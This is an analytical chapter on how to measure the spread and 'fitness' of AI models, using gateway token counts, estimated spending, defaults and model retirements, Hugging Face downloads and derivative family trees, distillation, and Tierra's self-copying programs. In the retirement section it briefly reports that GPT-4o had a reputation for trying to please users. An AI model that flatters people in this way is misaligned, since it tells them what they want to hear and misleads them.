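The largest published study of such traffic is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed over 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a gateway that offered more than 300 models in 2025. Three of the five authors worked for OpenRouter and two for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had a record of each request's time, model and number of tokens, but did not see what people wrote. Open-weight models' share of tokens grew to about a third by late 2025, and programming's share grew from about 11% early that year to over 50%.

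Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic representative, but the limitations they list contradict this. The data leave out companies' internal systems and models that people run on their own machines, and they miss much of the use by large businesses. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately developers, and over 80% of the tokens are in English. Small models lost share on the platform during 2025, but the researchers point out that people often run small models themselves, so total use of them may have grown. The spam filter in the invented example, with its 40 million copies on phones, would not appear in the data.

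Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week of 2025. A model whose traffic tripled over that year would have lost about nine tenths of its share of the total.

The most heavily used model in that November week was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, with 65 trillion tokens. An earlier version, V4.1-Flash, had 15.4 trillion. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that V4.1-Flash had ranked first six weeks before, with 41 trillion. The older version had therefore lost more than 60% of its traffic, while the two versions together had almost twice its earlier total. An analyst who tracks models individually would record a steep decline for V4.1-Flash even though use of the DeepSeek line grew rapidly.

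Rankings also depend on whether variants of a model are counted separately or together. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists them separately. In its data up to 6 September 2026, Tencent's Hy4 preview led with 14.7 trillion tokens, while two dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash had 12.4 trillion and 5.19 trillion. Added together, the DeepSeek versions would have come first. OpenRouter also warns that models divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce different token counts.

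### From tokens to running copies

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a service that processes one trillion tokens a day averages about 11.6 million tokens a second. A single stream of text from a large model might run at 50 tokens a second. At that speed, the service would average about 230,000 simultaneous streams. In general, the number of streams is *T*/(86,400 × *r*), where *T* is the number of tokens a day and *r* is the speed of one stream in tokens a second.

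This is usually far too high, because most published totals include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Reading is much faster, since a model can process many input tokens at once but writes one token at a time. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 an average request had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. At that ratio, a trillion tokens a day correspond to about 156 million requests a day. If the model reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 50, each request takes 1.2 seconds to read and 8 seconds to answer, so on average about 16,600 requests are in progress at any moment.

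Batching lowers the number of copies further. If one running copy handles 64 requests together, as in the earlier example of an operator with 64 users, 260 copies are enough. Idle time raises the number again, because demand varies over the day and an operator who wants to avoid delays has to keep spare copies loaded. If the copies are 40% full on average, the operator needs 650.

| Assumptions | Estimate for one trillion tokens a day |
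|---|---|
| Every token is output, at 50 a second | 230,000 streams |
| Each request has 6,000 tokens of input, read at 5,000 a second, and 400 of output | 16,600 streams |
| As above, with 64 requests sharing a copy | 260 copies |
| As above, with copies 40% full on average | 650 copies |

Only the ratio of input to output in this table comes from data. The speeds, batch size and idle time are illustrative, and operators seldom publish the real values. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed about 9.3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in late November. At that volume, the first row implies over 2 million streams and the last implies about 6,000 copies.

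Caching and idle time also complicate the estimate. Providers often store the results of processing a passage that many requests share, such as a set of instructions, and reuse them. The total can still include those tokens even though the model hardly had to process them. An AI agent may also spend minutes waiting for a program to finish, generating no tokens, so ten thousand working agents can need far fewer than ten thousand active streams.

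Growth is easier to estimate than absolute numbers, because a constant error in the conversion cancels out when an analyst divides this month's figure by last month's. But the conversion can change. Over the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, the average input per request rose from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400. Tokens per request therefore grew 3.9-fold. At the speeds assumed above, the time per request grew 2.8-fold, from 3.3 seconds to 9.2. Anyone who used tokens to track running copies over that period would have overstated their growth by about 40%.

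### Whether identical copies are offspring

When a developer starts a thousand more copies of a model, one can describe this as a thousand births or as the growth of one individual. Biologists face the same choice with organisms that multiply without sex. Many dandelions make seeds without fertilisation, and aphids give birth to daughters without mating for much of the summer. In both cases, the offspring have the same genes as their mother, apart from new mutations.

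The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?* (1977) that evolutionary biologists should treat such a clone as one individual. He compared a clone of dandelions to a very large tree with no trunk, its parts scattered over a field. On his view, a new aphid in summer is likewise an addition to an existing body, and the clone reproduces only when it produces eggs sexually.

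In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins instead distinguished reproduction from growth by whether the new body starts from a single cell. A mutation in that cell spreads to the whole body and can pass to all its descendants, so members of a clone can come to differ and selection can act among them. By this test, an aphid produced without mating counts as offspring, while a new shoot from a strawberry runner counts as growth.

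Running copies of a model count as growth on either view. Copying a file of weights normally introduces no changes, and a new copy doesn't go through training again, so the copy is closer to a strawberry shoot than to an aphid. Fine-tuning the weights creates a model that can differ from its parent, which makes fine-tuned models better candidates for offspring. Agents that keep notes are harder to classify, because two copies with identical weights can accumulate different notes, and the difference becomes heritable if a new copy receives an old one's notes.

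Whether additional copies count as growth or reproduction doesn't affect a model's share of all running copies, but it affects how much one can learn from a change in that share. Suppose a model that is more willing to take risks than its rival grows from 10,000 copies to 30,000. All 30,000 copies also have the same price, brand and developer, so together they are one observation about whether risk-taking helps a model spread. An analyst who treats them as 30,000 independent individuals will be far too confident that chance played no part. For most questions about selection, it is therefore better to treat the number of copies as the size of one individual. Size still matters, as it does for a tree, because a large tree usually produces more seeds.

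### Tokens and revenue

No major developer publishes revenue for each set of weights. Alphabet reports revenue by business segment, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's revenue at $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. The increase came largely from businesses buying AI services and infrastructure, but the segment also sells storage and computing power unrelated to Gemini. Gemini also helps answer queries in Google Search, which earns money from advertising, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that income to credit to the model.

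Gateways estimate spending by multiplying each model's tokens by its published price. Vercel, which hosts websites and runs a gateway for business software, does this monthly. Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, calls its version "wallet share" and warns that the figure is not what it bills. Neither estimate accounts for private discounts.

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic received 65% of estimated spending on Vercel's gateway with 30% of the tokens. DeepSeek processed a quarter of the tokens. Its V4 Flash was the most successful model by tokens, with nearly a fifth of the total, but its price per token was a sixteenth of the average, which works out to a little over 1% of spending. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 received 13.2% of spending.

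Cheaper models do not always process more tokens. In the OpenRouter study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed about 1.5 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 13 times the price, so customers spent roughly 21 times as much on it. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand responds weakly to price, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Expensive models are often more capable, and a comparison that ignores capability can hide a strong response to price among models of similar quality.

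A model can also be ahead on a measure without gaining on it, and fitness concerns the gain. The shares of open-weight models on Vercel's gateway show how much current share and growth in share can differ.

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The token share had passed 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

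Between April and June, open-weight models gained quickly on closed ones in tokens but showed no clear gain in spending. Between July and August, they gained in both. The ratio of open-weight to closed tokens rose by a factor of about 2.3 and the ratio of spending by about 1.7, which correspond to selection coefficients of 1.3 and 0.7 per month with closed models as the reference. Open-weight models were therefore the fitter group by both measures, although they still received only a seventh of the spending in August.

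These coefficients describe a group whose members keep changing. Almost all of the group's rise in spending share in July came from two developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, which had each released a new model within the previous two months. The group could therefore have grown without any increase in the number of running copies of existing models. Vercel's July figures count only four developers as open-weight, so any change to that list would alter the trend.

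Even exact revenue figures would measure a model's reproduction only indirectly, because the company may spend the money on a successor that inherits nothing from the model that earned it. A model can also spread without earning any direct revenue. In October 2026, the analyst Patience (2026) noted in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either of two new models, the closed Muse Wonder and the open-weight Muse Spark Open. Both would have a fitness of zero by direct revenue, although anyone can copy and modify Muse Spark Open. Revenue is most useful for judging which companies can afford to train more models.

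### Defaults, bundling and free access

A large share of AI use happens without anyone choosing a model. Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month covers its consumer products, including the AI features of its search engine. Someone who looks up a train timetable may trigger an AI summary they never read, adding several hundred tokens to the total. A company can multiply a model's running copies within days by adding such a feature to a product that already has a vast number of users.

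Defaults have a similar effect. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the vast majority of usage in its chatbot, ChatGPT, had shifted to the model GPT-5.2. At the time, only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI assigned a model to everyone else, so its settings account for much of the shift.

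Free offers can produce sudden surges in usage. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming often made up over 80% of the tokens for xAI's models until late November 2025, when the share of other uses suddenly grew. Several consumer apps were offering one of the models for free at the time. They left xAI out of one comparison of programming traffic because the company had been giving its model away. Dataconomy reports that promotions in coding tools also raised the token count of MiniMax M2.5. Two of the ten most used entries in OpenRouter's September 2026 ranking were free variants, MiniMax M3 with 5.02 trillion tokens and Nemotron 3 Ultra with 3.64 trillion.

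A count of running copies should include those that serve free or default users, but these copies inflate the count as a measure of how much people prefer the model or how much its traits helped it to spread. Where the data allow, an analyst should report free and paid tokens separately and repeat the count after a promotion ends. Estimated spending only partly corrects the problem, because Vercel values every request at the published price, even when the customer paid a discounted one.

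### Retirement

A developer can end the use of a closed model whenever it chooses, however popular the model is. In the best-known case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model returned only for paying subscribers. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for trying to please people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

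On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The protests had delayed its retirement by about six months. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

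That percentage understates the demand among people who had a choice. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were subscribers, for example, and the 0.1% referred to all users, then 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. The number of people could also be large, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000.

When GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, OpenAI kept it available through the API, so other companies' software could still run it. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So some of the model's manner may have passed to its successors because people asked for it, whether or not OpenAI reused any of the weights. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users trying to recreate the model for themselves. A count of GPT-4o's running copies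 in ChatGPT misses all of this. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Governments can also interrupt a model's use. Claude Fable 5 disappeared from Vercel's gateway for three weeks because of export controls and returned on 1 July 2026. A count that ended in late June would have recorded it as extinct. Its daily traffic returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Someone who saw only the daily totals would conclude that the old customers had come back.

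Many models lose most of their traffic long before anyone withdraws them. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of six weeks in November 2026. If a model's use halved every six weeks, about 5% would remain after half a year. This is probably faster than the typical decline across AI use in general, because Vercel customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Even on gateways, some users stay much longer. Of the OpenRouter users who took up Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% were still active five months later, which would mean a half-life of nearly four months. Aubakirova and colleagues describe these groups as unusually loyal, and users who arrived later left sooner.

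Developers who retire an open-weight model can stop hosting it and delete the original files, but they can't switch off the copies that other people have downloaded.

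## Counting downloads and derivative models

Hugging Face runs the largest public library of open-weight models. It publishes a download count for each model, and many developers state which earlier model they built theirs from. Researchers use these records to study how open-weight models spread and reproduce. Downloads reflect a model's growth, in the sense used earlier, while derivative models are closer to offspring.

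By the end of November 2026, the library had over 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the summer survey, reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of models received 99.2% of all downloads.

### What counts as a download

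A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's weights may fill dozens of them. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform avoids counting every file by counting only requests for certain "query files". The default is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design. Every request for a query file counts as one download, even a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it. A program can therefore add a download just by checking whether its stored copy is up to date.

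Each file in the GGUF format, which many people use to run models on their own computers, counts as a separate download. If a folder contains the same model at ten levels of compression, downloading the whole folder counts as ten downloads. Counts can also be too low. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a model without a recognised query file can show zero downloads no matter how many people fetch its weights.

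Hugging Face's download figures for models include repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. But for datasets, it counts all the files that one IP address requests within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Publishers can buy logs of individual requests for their own models and use them to estimate the number of distinct users, but outsiders comparing rival models can't get these logs.

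The published totals can go down. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a forum thread from June 2026, a user reported that the all-time count for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen by 10.4%. Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue. Anyone who estimates daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next should treat a negative result as a correction to the counter and keep the raw totals in case of later corrections.

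### Automated downloads, stored copies and other platforms

Many downloads come from software tests. Programmers often set up tests that run whenever someone changes the code, and a test may fetch a small model each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. A team that ran 100 such tests a day would add 36,500 downloads a year.

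Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that, by the ordinary public count, a single small model had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. That model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts sentences into lists of numbers for use in search. The platform has grown, but much of the difference probably comes from programs that repeatedly request the same file.

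For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues also ignored any download of a model more than a year old, because automated programs keep requesting old models long after most people have stopped using them. This filter also removes real use. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models in August 2026 dated from 2022. The filter would give each of them zero downloads for 2026, even if hospitals or search engines still relied on them.

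Other practices make the count too low. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, notes that a company may download a model once and then run it on its own machines indefinitely. Cloud providers store copies for their customers, and some users download models from other platforms, such as ModelScope.

These errors don't cancel out, because tests mostly inflate the download counts of small models, while the counts probably miss more of the use of large models, which are run from stored copies. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters (individual weights) account for 83% of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion for 1%. This ratio is not a reliable estimate of how many copies of each are running. Lambert and Brand reduce the problem with a "relative adoption metric", which compares a model's downloads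 over time with a target for its size class. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its own.

### Fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges

Hugging Face distinguishes four types of derivative, including fine-tunes and adapters. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model's weights further on new data. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay unchanged. The adapter file can be less than a hundredth the size of the original model, but it doesn't work without that model.

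A quantization stores each weight with less precision. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so the model can run on cheaper hardware, and its behaviour should stay nearly the same. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest kind averages corresponding weights, so 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another become 0.4 in the merged model.

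In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that fine-tunes are the most likely to have descendants, and that adapters and quantizations are far less likely to. One likely reason is that a developer who wants to train a model further can usually go back to the full-precision original. Under the earlier distinction between growth and reproduction, a quantization is closer to another copy of its parent than to an offspring. The paper also found that merges are much rarer than the other types.

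A few repackaged models, however, have many derivatives. The account Unsloth publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. It was the third-largest source of derivatives on the platform in August 2026, according to Constellation Research. A developer who trains one of Unsloth's versions of a Qwen model may name Unsloth's version as the parent, although the weights came from Qwen.

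Merged models can also be useful parents. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares merging to sexual reproduction because it can combine abilities that arose in separate lineages. In Gilestro's experiments, merges of specialised language models outperformed each of their parents. Merging failed when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, but not simply because their weights had drifted apart.

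### The family trees of 1.86 million models

In 2025, Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata (labels such as licence, languages and task) of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. When a developer declares a model's parent, the platform adds a tag with the parent's name and usually the type of derivative. The researchers linked each model to its declared parents and called any group of models connected by these links a family.

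One of these families descends from Granite 3.1, a language model made by IBM. It had 147 members across five generations, including the original. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. All 128 members of the later generations descended from two of the fine-tunes, and one of these had many more offspring than the other. Counting only direct derivatives would have given all 18 the same weight.

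Many of the families were broad and shallow, with most members made directly from one popular model, but some lines of descent reached nearly 40 generations. Long lines were unusual. The researchers recorded 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, excluding merges, adapters and quantizations. In about 21% of these, the parent was also a fine-tune with a declared parent, and in about 6% the line went back at least one generation further. Even a very long line doesn't prove that many people found a model worth building on, because one developer can upload each stage of a project as the child of the previous stage.

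Parentage was also very concentrated. The 191,072 fine-tunes formed about 120 million pairs of siblings, an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tune. Most families are much smaller than that, but the average is high because a parent with thousands of children contributes thousands of fine-tunes that each have thousands of siblings. This concentration reduces the effective population size, which determines how strongly chance affects the population.

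The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off. A family near the top of its curve can have more members than a younger family but be gaining fewer each month, so its total size overstates its current fitness. The shape alone doesn't show that a fitter rival displaced the family, since developers may have run out of new uses for the model.

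### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by treating each model's metadata as its genes. They turned the metadata into a list of numbers, one per term, with more weight on rare terms. They calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of lists, which is 1 if the terms occur in the same proportions and 0 if the models share no terms. Related models were more similar than random pairs, and two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent.

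Random changes would produce the opposite result. Suppose a parent model has 100 traits and ten of them change at random in each child. Each child then differs from the parent in ten traits, but two children differ from each other in about 19, because the same trait seldom changes in both. If the same ten changes occur in both children, they still differ from the parent in ten traits but are identical to each other. The observed result suggests that developers tend to change models in similar ways.

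In about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the two models had different licences. Laufer and colleagues looked for an ordering of the 20 most common licences in which changes would mostly run from earlier to later ones. If changes were equally common in both directions, any ordering would match only about half of them. The best ordering matched 84%. Changes tended to run from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0. Some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence. They infer that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action, although some developers may just have been careless.

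Derivatives also generally listed fewer languages than their parents, and English became more common. Because a model can list several languages, the researchers measured change by dividing the number of languages that parent and child share by the number that either one lists, then subtracting the result from 1. If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, the change is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds.

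The listed task differed in 23% of parent–child pairs, and 95% of these changes fitted a single ordering of tasks. This ordering runs from basic tasks, such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation to classification and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The researchers hypothesize that it mirrors the stages of AI development.

All these findings describe the models' labels rather than their weights. A model that lists only English may still write good French if its developer named only the language of the new training data. Software can also make siblings look alike, because two developers who use the same training program may get the same tags and standard text even if they train their models to do different things. About 30% of derivatives had a description that contained a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a derivative's description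 was on average only about half as long as its parent's.

The changes also do not show that selection favours permissive licences. Suppose every model with a Gemma licence has exactly one child, and every child switches to Apache 2.0. The permissive licence will spread even though all the models have the same fitness. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. To detect selection, one would have to check whether models with permissive licences have more children than comparable models with restrictive ones.

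### A procedure for counting lineages

The first decision is which types of derivative to count. In a hypothetical example, the base model Oak has ten quantizations and two fine-tunes, and the base model Elm has two quantizations and five fine-tunes. Someone then merges one of Oak's fine-tunes with one of Elm's. Each quantization has 1,000 downloads, and the fine-tunes and the merge have 100 each.

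| Counting rule | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| All descendants, with the merge counted once for each family | 13 | 8 |
| All descendants, with the merge split equally | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| No quantizations, with the merge split equally | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Downloads of all descendants, with the merge split equally | 10,250 | 2,550 |

Oak ranks first under every counting rule except the one that excludes quantizations. That rule is the best one for studying which model produces new variants, because quantizations change behaviour very little. It would be the wrong rule for studying how widely a family's weights spread, because quantizations account for most of the downloads.

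A merge has several parents, so counting it requires a rule. Counting the merge in full for both families gives a total of 21, although only 20 descendants exist. Splitting it equally gives the correct total, and this also works over several generations. If someone merges the Oak–Elm model with a model from a third family, Oak and Elm each get a quarter of the result and the third family gets half. If a developer reports that a merge used 90% of one parent and 10% of the other, a 90:10 split is better. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges when they measured resemblance, and used only the first parent listed when they measured the depth of the trees. The first-parent rule is simple, but if developers listed parents alphabetically, it would credit Elm with every Oak–Elm merge.

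If a model has no parent tag, its developer may have trained it from scratch or may have failed to declare its parent. Suppose that of 100 known derivatives, 30 have tags for Oak, 20 have tags for Elm and 50 have no parent tag. Oak's share could be from 30% to 80%. Dropping the 50 untagged models gives 60%, but this is a good estimate only if developers who build on Oak are as likely to declare a parent as those who build on Elm. It is safer to report the range as well.

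The analyst also has to decide what counts as one family. Laufer and colleagues treated Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as the founders of separate families, because neither is declared as the other's parent. This makes sense for tracing weights. Someone measuring the success of Alibaba's models would want to combine them, but should then divide the total by the number of models released. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models with over 300,000 derivatives, or about 650 per release. A developer with only ten releases could have a much smaller family but a higher average fitness.

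The count should end on a fixed date and cover the same number of months after each parent's release. Creation dates on Hugging Face are reliable only from March 2022, because the platform gave all older models the date it introduced the field. The analyst should also save a copy of the metadata, since developers can delete models or change their tags.

Requiring a minimum number of downloads removes derivatives that nobody uses, but the choice of threshold can greatly change the result. Lambert and Brand required more than five lifetime downloads and still found that spam had caused most of a spike in Qwen derivatives in June 2024. Longpre and colleagues used a threshold of 200, which kept 45% of the platform's 1.88 million models in 2025. According to figures reported by 华尔街见闻, only 14.4% of 2.96 million models had reached 200 downloads by the summer of 2026. That is about 426,000 models,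 half as many as Longpre and colleagues counted. Unless developers had deleted several hundred thousand models with more than 200 downloads, the two sources must have counted downloads differently.

### How the ranking of families changes

In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google models, according to Constellation Research. The Qwen count had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own August figure for Qwen, over 300,000, is about twice Hugging Face's, possibly because the two companies included different platforms or types of derivative.

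Qwen would still lead if GGUF conversions, most of which are quantizations, were excluded. The AI Wire reports that there were 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and that Qwen's own team had published only 54 of them. If Qwen's total of 151,448 includes all of these conversions, removing them leaves 122,917, which is still far more than Google's full total. But excluding repackaged models would probably lower Unsloth's position, because it specializes in them.

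Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF files and conversions to MLX, a format for Apple computers. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Qwen's lead is larger in new derivatives than in total derivatives because older families had years to accumulate derivatives before Qwen became popular.

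Weighting by use changes the ranking. Longpre and colleagues measured downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The publisher lmstudio-community, which mainly repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers, had the largest share at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. They point out that one can also credit each download to the model that the downloaded one was derived from. For example, if half of lmstudio-community's downloads were of Qwen models and none were of DeepSeek's, crediting them this way would raise Qwen's share to 12.8%, ahead of DeepSeek's.

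Monthly token counts for the ten most used open-weight models on OpenRouter give another ranking. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of these tokens and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Meta's share had fallen from 37.4% to zero in a year, which means that no Llama model was in the top ten. People may still have been using Llama models, and they were still making many new models from them.

| Measure | Leader | Others |
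|---|---|---|
| All derivatives, August 2026 | Qwen, 151,448 | Google, 82,506 |
| New derivatives without GGUF or MLX conversions, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% |
| Downloads of models created from August 2024 to August 2025, by publisher | lmstudio-community, 16.4% | DeepSeek, 9.6%; Qwen, 4.6% |
| Tokens of leading open-weight models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31.1% | Xiaomi, 27.2% |

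Lambert and Brand conclude that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That may be true of broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but the table shows it doesn't hold for the ranking of individual families. The evidence is strong that developers build on Qwen more than on any other family, but it doesn't show that Qwen models are used the most.

### Inferring missing parents from weights and outputs

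Declared links can be incomplete or wrong, so researchers also look for signs of descent in the models themselves. Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues have called for an "atlas" of the models on Hugging Face. According to Laufer and colleagues, Horwitz's group mapped the relationships within certain families and published a dataset of 1.1 million models.

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tune is much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. One can measure the distance between two models with the same architecture by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding weights. Linking each model to its nearest neighbours then gives a possible family tree.

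Suppose models X and Y are 1 unit apart, X and Z are also 1 unit apart, and Y and Z are 1.4 units apart. We would expect these distances if Y and Z were both fine-tunes of X and had changed in unrelated ways. Y and Z would then be closer to their parent than to each other, the reverse of what Laufer and colleagues found in metadata. But the distances would be the same if Y were the parent of X and X the parent of Z. Upload dates can help to choose between these trees, and so can the size of the weights. Laufer and colleagues cite a finding that models with larger weights tend to be higher in the family tree.

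This method requires access to the weights, and it works poorly if a developer has changed the architecture. Comparing outputs avoids both problems. PhyloLM, a method that Nicolas Yax and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts a measure of genetic distance from biology. It treats each prompt as a gene and the possible continuations as variants of that gene. If two models give continuation *a* with probabilities *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*), their similarity on one prompt is

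*S* = Σ *p*(*a*)*q*(*a*) / √(Σ *p*(*a*)² × Σ *q*(*a*)²)

and the distance between them is −ln *S*. For example, one model might continue a sentence with "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40% of the time, while another always chooses "cat". Their similarity is 0.4/√0.52, or about 0.55, and their distance is about 0.59. Two models with identical probabilities have a distance of zero. Combining many prompts gives a more reliable distance, from which standard methods in biology can build a tree.

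Similar outputs don't prove that one model descends from another, because two developers may have trained separate models on much of the same text or used the same third model to write their training examples. Output comparisons are best used to find relationships to investigate. A close match in weights is much stronger evidence that one model's weights came from the other's or that both share an ancestor.

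### Distillation as unrecorded descent

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The student can have a different architecture, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's, so a count of derivative models based on weights will miss the relationship. Developers may also leave the teacher out of the student's metadata, especially if the teacher's terms of use forbid training on its outputs.

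A student can also inherit its weights from one model and its behaviour from another. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several Qwen models that it had trained on answers from its own model R1, from which they learned R1's style of reasoning. A family tree based on weights puts these models in Qwen's family, but a measure of how a reasoning habit spreads should count them at least partly in DeepSeek's.

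Gilestro treats training on another model's output as inheritance, and cites cases in which models generated over 98% of the data used to align a leading model. The inheritance is incomplete because the student model is trained on a limited sample of the teacher's output. If a teacher shows some behaviour once in every 10,000 answers, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 answers contains no example of it. Using several teachers can also dilute a trait. If one of four teachers shows a behaviour 40% of the time and the others never do, it appears in 10% of their pooled answers. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents.

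When developers disclose a teacher model, an analyst can record distillation as a separate type of link and report results with and without it. Counting these links as ordinary fine-tunes would hide that distillation passes on behaviour without weights. Undisclosed distillation is a particular problem with closed models, which appear to have no public descendants even if thousands of open-weight models were trained on their answers.

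## Fitness of agents that are bred or copy themselves

Family trees on Hugging Face show only the relationships that developers declare. In some other systems, the software that makes each offspring also logs its parent and time of birth, so researchers can count descendants exactly. It is harder to explain why some agents leave more descendants than others. Fitness may be explicit, meaning that a designer's scoring rule assigns it, or implicit, meaning that it emerges from how well agents copy themselves in their surroundings.

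### Programs that copy themselves

The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known system with emergent fitness, Tierra, in about 1990. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a block of computer memory that holds about 60,000 instructions and starts with one 80-instruction program that only copies itself. Processor time stands in for energy, and memory for living space. Random errors occasionally change an instruction. A routine called the reaper makes room by removing the oldest programs and those that have made the most errors. Ray writes in *Tierra* that the only clearly defined criterion of fitness is the ability to replicate.

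An observer can calculate a program's fitness from its copying rate and lifespan. A program that makes a copy every ten minutes and lasts an hour leaves six offspring. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the 80-instruction ancestor. Short programs spread because they took less time to copy, although Ray had not rewarded them for being short.

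Other programs dropped their copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. Programs immune to these parasites then appeared, followed by "hyper-parasites" that used the parasites' activity to copy themselves. A parasite alone in memory would leave no offspring, so its fitness depends on which other programs are present. Ray considers self-copying important for this reason. If the experimenter's software did the copying, the experimenter would have to set the rules of selection beforehand, and would probably never have thought of rewarding parasitism.

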